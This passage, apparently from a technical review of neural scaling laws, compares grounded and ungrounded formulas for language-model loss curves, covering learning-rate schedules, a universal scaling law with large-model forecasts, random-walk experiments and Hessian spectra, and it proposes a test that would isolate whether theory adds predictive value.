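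Their explanation of schedules is more of a test for grounding. On a quadratic surface where the noise changes slowly, the losses under an old schedule and a new one, compared at the same summed rate $\tau$, should be related by

$$L_{\text{new}}(\tau) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\tau) + c\,\left[\eta_{\text{new}}(\tau) - \eta_{\text{old}}(\tau)\right] V_{\text{new}}(\tau),$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the gradient after adjusting for the optimiser. The theory gives $c = 1/4$, apart from a smaller term that Qiu and colleagues left out. When they fitted $c$ to real loss curves, a single value of 0.21 worked across schedules, model sizes and lengths of training.

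This result comes closest in this section to confirming a mechanism. The variance is measured, the theory predicts the remaining constant, and the fitted value is close to that prediction. However, the formula requires the gradient variance under the new schedule. A developer could measure that on a small model, because its ratio to the reducible loss followed nearly the same curve at every size. Restoring the omitted term sometimes made the predictions worse, and Qiu and colleagues can't explain why the variance tracks the reducible loss when theory suggests that it should track the total loss.

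### The universal scaling law

In November 2026 a team at Meta turned collapse into a forecasting method. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combine it with an ordinary power law for the final loss:

$$L(x) = \left(1 - \Phi(x)\right) F + \Phi(x)\left(E + A\,C^{-a}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the shared curve, which equals 1 at the end of training, and $F$ is a fitted offset. The fraction $x$ is measured from the end of a short burn-in period, whose length is another fitted constant. All models in a family must use the same ratio of tokens to parameters. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) reports that shared curves appear even when the batch size changes during training.

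For the shape of $\Phi$, Bu and colleagues turn to convex optimisation, the theory of minimising bowl-shaped functions. If $s(x)$ is the learning rate as a fraction of its peak and $S(x)$ is its running total, the theory suggests

$$\Phi(x) \propto G + \frac{1}{S(x) + Q} + R\,s(x),$$

with $G$, $Q$ and $R$ fitted. The middle term shrinks as training covers more distance, and the last is noise proportional to the current rate. Quadratic models have similar parts, but this theory assumes no power law in the curvature or anywhere else. Two quite different accounts of training can therefore produce similar loss curves, so a good fit to a curve is weak evidence for either account. The convex theory does make one firmer prediction. According to *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026), the final loss of a model of fixed size should approach its floor as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates, which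 at a constant batch size means a data exponent of 0.5. Barkeshli and colleagues' separate fits to the Chinchilla runs averaged 0.41.

Bu and colleagues fitted their law to models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and predicted the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model. The error averaged 0.16% and stayed below 0.5%. The compute gap was only a factor of about 3, and the forecast did not use the convex formula for $\Phi$, because it took the shape of $\Phi$ from the average of the smaller models' measured curves. Most of the accuracy came from the two offsets, $F$ and the burn-in. Setting $F$ equal to $E$, as Qiu and colleagues had done, and leaving out the burn-in raised the average error to 1.06%. Fitting $F$ but leaving out the burn-in gave 0.71%. A separately fitted $F$ is harder to interpret, however, because in Qiu and colleagues' derivation the curves collapse exactly only if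 the offset is the irreducible loss.

A second forecast extrapolates much further. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, using about 130 times the compute of the largest of Microsoft's smaller models. Bu and colleagues fitted $\Phi$ to the smaller models and to the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 published checkpoints, then predicted the rest. The average error was 0.34%, and the final loss was within 0.3% of the prediction.

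This is by far the largest model in any of these tests, but the result says little about grounding. At the end of training $\Phi$ is 1, so the forecast of the final loss is just the power law in compute:

$$L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428\,\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)^{-0.177}$$

Bu and colleagues took this law from Microsoft rather than fitting it themselves. If Microsoft fitted it without using the large run, a plain power law with a floor predicted the loss of a trillion-parameter model to within 0.3%, without any model of training. The predicted loss is about 0.80, of which 0.11 is reducible, so the error is under 3% of the reducible part. The shared curve adds a forecast of the loss during training, which a developer could use to notice early that a run has gone wrong.

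### Power laws without power laws in the data

The regression theories assume power laws in the data or in features computed from it. The random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues are evidence against this assumption, because they contain no power laws. The walks take place on graphs where every pair of points has the same chance of being connected, so nearly all points have a similar number of neighbours. Even the spectrum of the graph follows no power law.

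To check how closely the loss followed a power law, they compared the power-law fit with an exponential fit, each with a floor. The last two columns show the exponential fit's mean squared error divided by the power law's.

| Training sequences | Size exponent | Data exponent | Error ratio, model size | Error ratio, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 | 8 | 58 |
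| Random graph, about 8,000 points | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7 | 24 |
| The same kind of graph, unequal step probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 | 6 | 41 |
| Word pairs from real text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 56 | 392 |
| Real web text | 0.35 | 0.51 | 11 | 53 |

By this measure, loss on the random walks follows a power law almost as clearly as loss on web text does. The word pairs, whose frequencies follow a kind of power law, give the clearest result, so power laws in the data may make the scaling cleaner even if they aren't necessary for it. But walks on graphs designed to have power laws, in which a few points have very many connections, scaled no more cleanly than walks on uniform graphs.

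An exponential curve is a weak baseline, and fitting better than one over a limited range doesn't show that the loss follows a power law exactly. A power law in data is also expected, since even a learner that only counts steps has one. It is harder to explain why loss also follows a power law in model size.

The experiment is a smaller problem for the noisy quadratic system than for explanations based on power laws in text, because the system assumes power laws in the curvature, the noise and the initial error without specifying their source.

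### Spectra inside the network

A defender of grounded formulas can reply that the relevant power laws arise in the network. The curvatures of a loss surface are the eigenvalues of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and they depend on the architecture and the state of training as well as on the data. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) compared trained and randomly initialised networks and found that the eigenvalues approximately follow a power law in the trained ones. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) studied networks that recognise digits and small photographs. It found no power law in the curvature of untrained networks, but it did find one in the gradient noise both before and after training.

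These results make the reply plausible, since training apparently creates the power law in the curvature. But they also undermine the formula the reply is meant to defend, because the noisy quadratic system uses a single power law for the curvature throughout training, and the results suggest that none exists at the start. The assumption about noise is better supported.

Those networks were small and did not model language. Li and Maddison cite a 2025 paper by Qian-Yuan Tang and colleagues, *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, for the finding that curvatures also follow power laws in language models. Meterez and colleagues' measurements on a 150-million-parameter model agree, at least for the smaller curvatures. So the assumed power-law form has direct support, even though the fitted exponents don't match the measured one.

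Knowing that the curvature follows a power law is also not enough to predict a loss curve. Bordelon and colleagues studied an image classifier that improved faster than its measured exponents implied.

### An experiment that would isolate grounding

The most useful opponent for the noisy quadratic system would be an ungrounded twin, a formula with similar abilities and no model of training behind it. With $B$ as the batch size and $K$ as the number of updates, one candidate is

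$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{G}{K^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + \frac{H}{B^{\nu}}.$$

The twin formula has eight constants, the same number as the noisy quadratic system with its LayerNorm constant. Size and training interact through $k$, and a bigger batch reduces the noise. Researchers could fit both formulas to the same runs, once with the runs that vary batch size and once without them (fixing $H$ at zero), and compare their forecasts at compute gaps of 10, 100 and 1,000. Li and Maddison's existing runs would be enough. If the twin's forecasts were as accurate as the original's, the advantage over the additive formula would come from the shape or the extra data, and a developer could use both without the theory.

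If the original formula did better, the next step would be to test its constants. Researchers would measure how quickly the curvature and the noise fall off in small trained models, put those exponents into the formula and fit only the remaining constants. They would then compare its forecasts with those made using freely fitted exponents and deliberately wrong ones. The forecasts far beyond the fitted range would matter most, because closer to it the other constants could probably compensate for a wrong exponent. If the measured exponents forecast no better than the wrong ones, that would mean the formula fits the loss well but its constants don't represent the quantities they are named after.

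One test would be to change the schedule or learning rate and predict the loss without refitting. The twin can't predict the effect of such a change at all, so the fair comparison is with the multi-power law, fitted to the same number of loss curves.

Random walks would make a good final case because researchers can remove the power laws from the data and then check whether they still appear in the network. If the curvature in those networks did not follow a power law, the noisy quadratic system should forecast badly. If it still forecast well, its accuracy would not come from its assumption about curvature.
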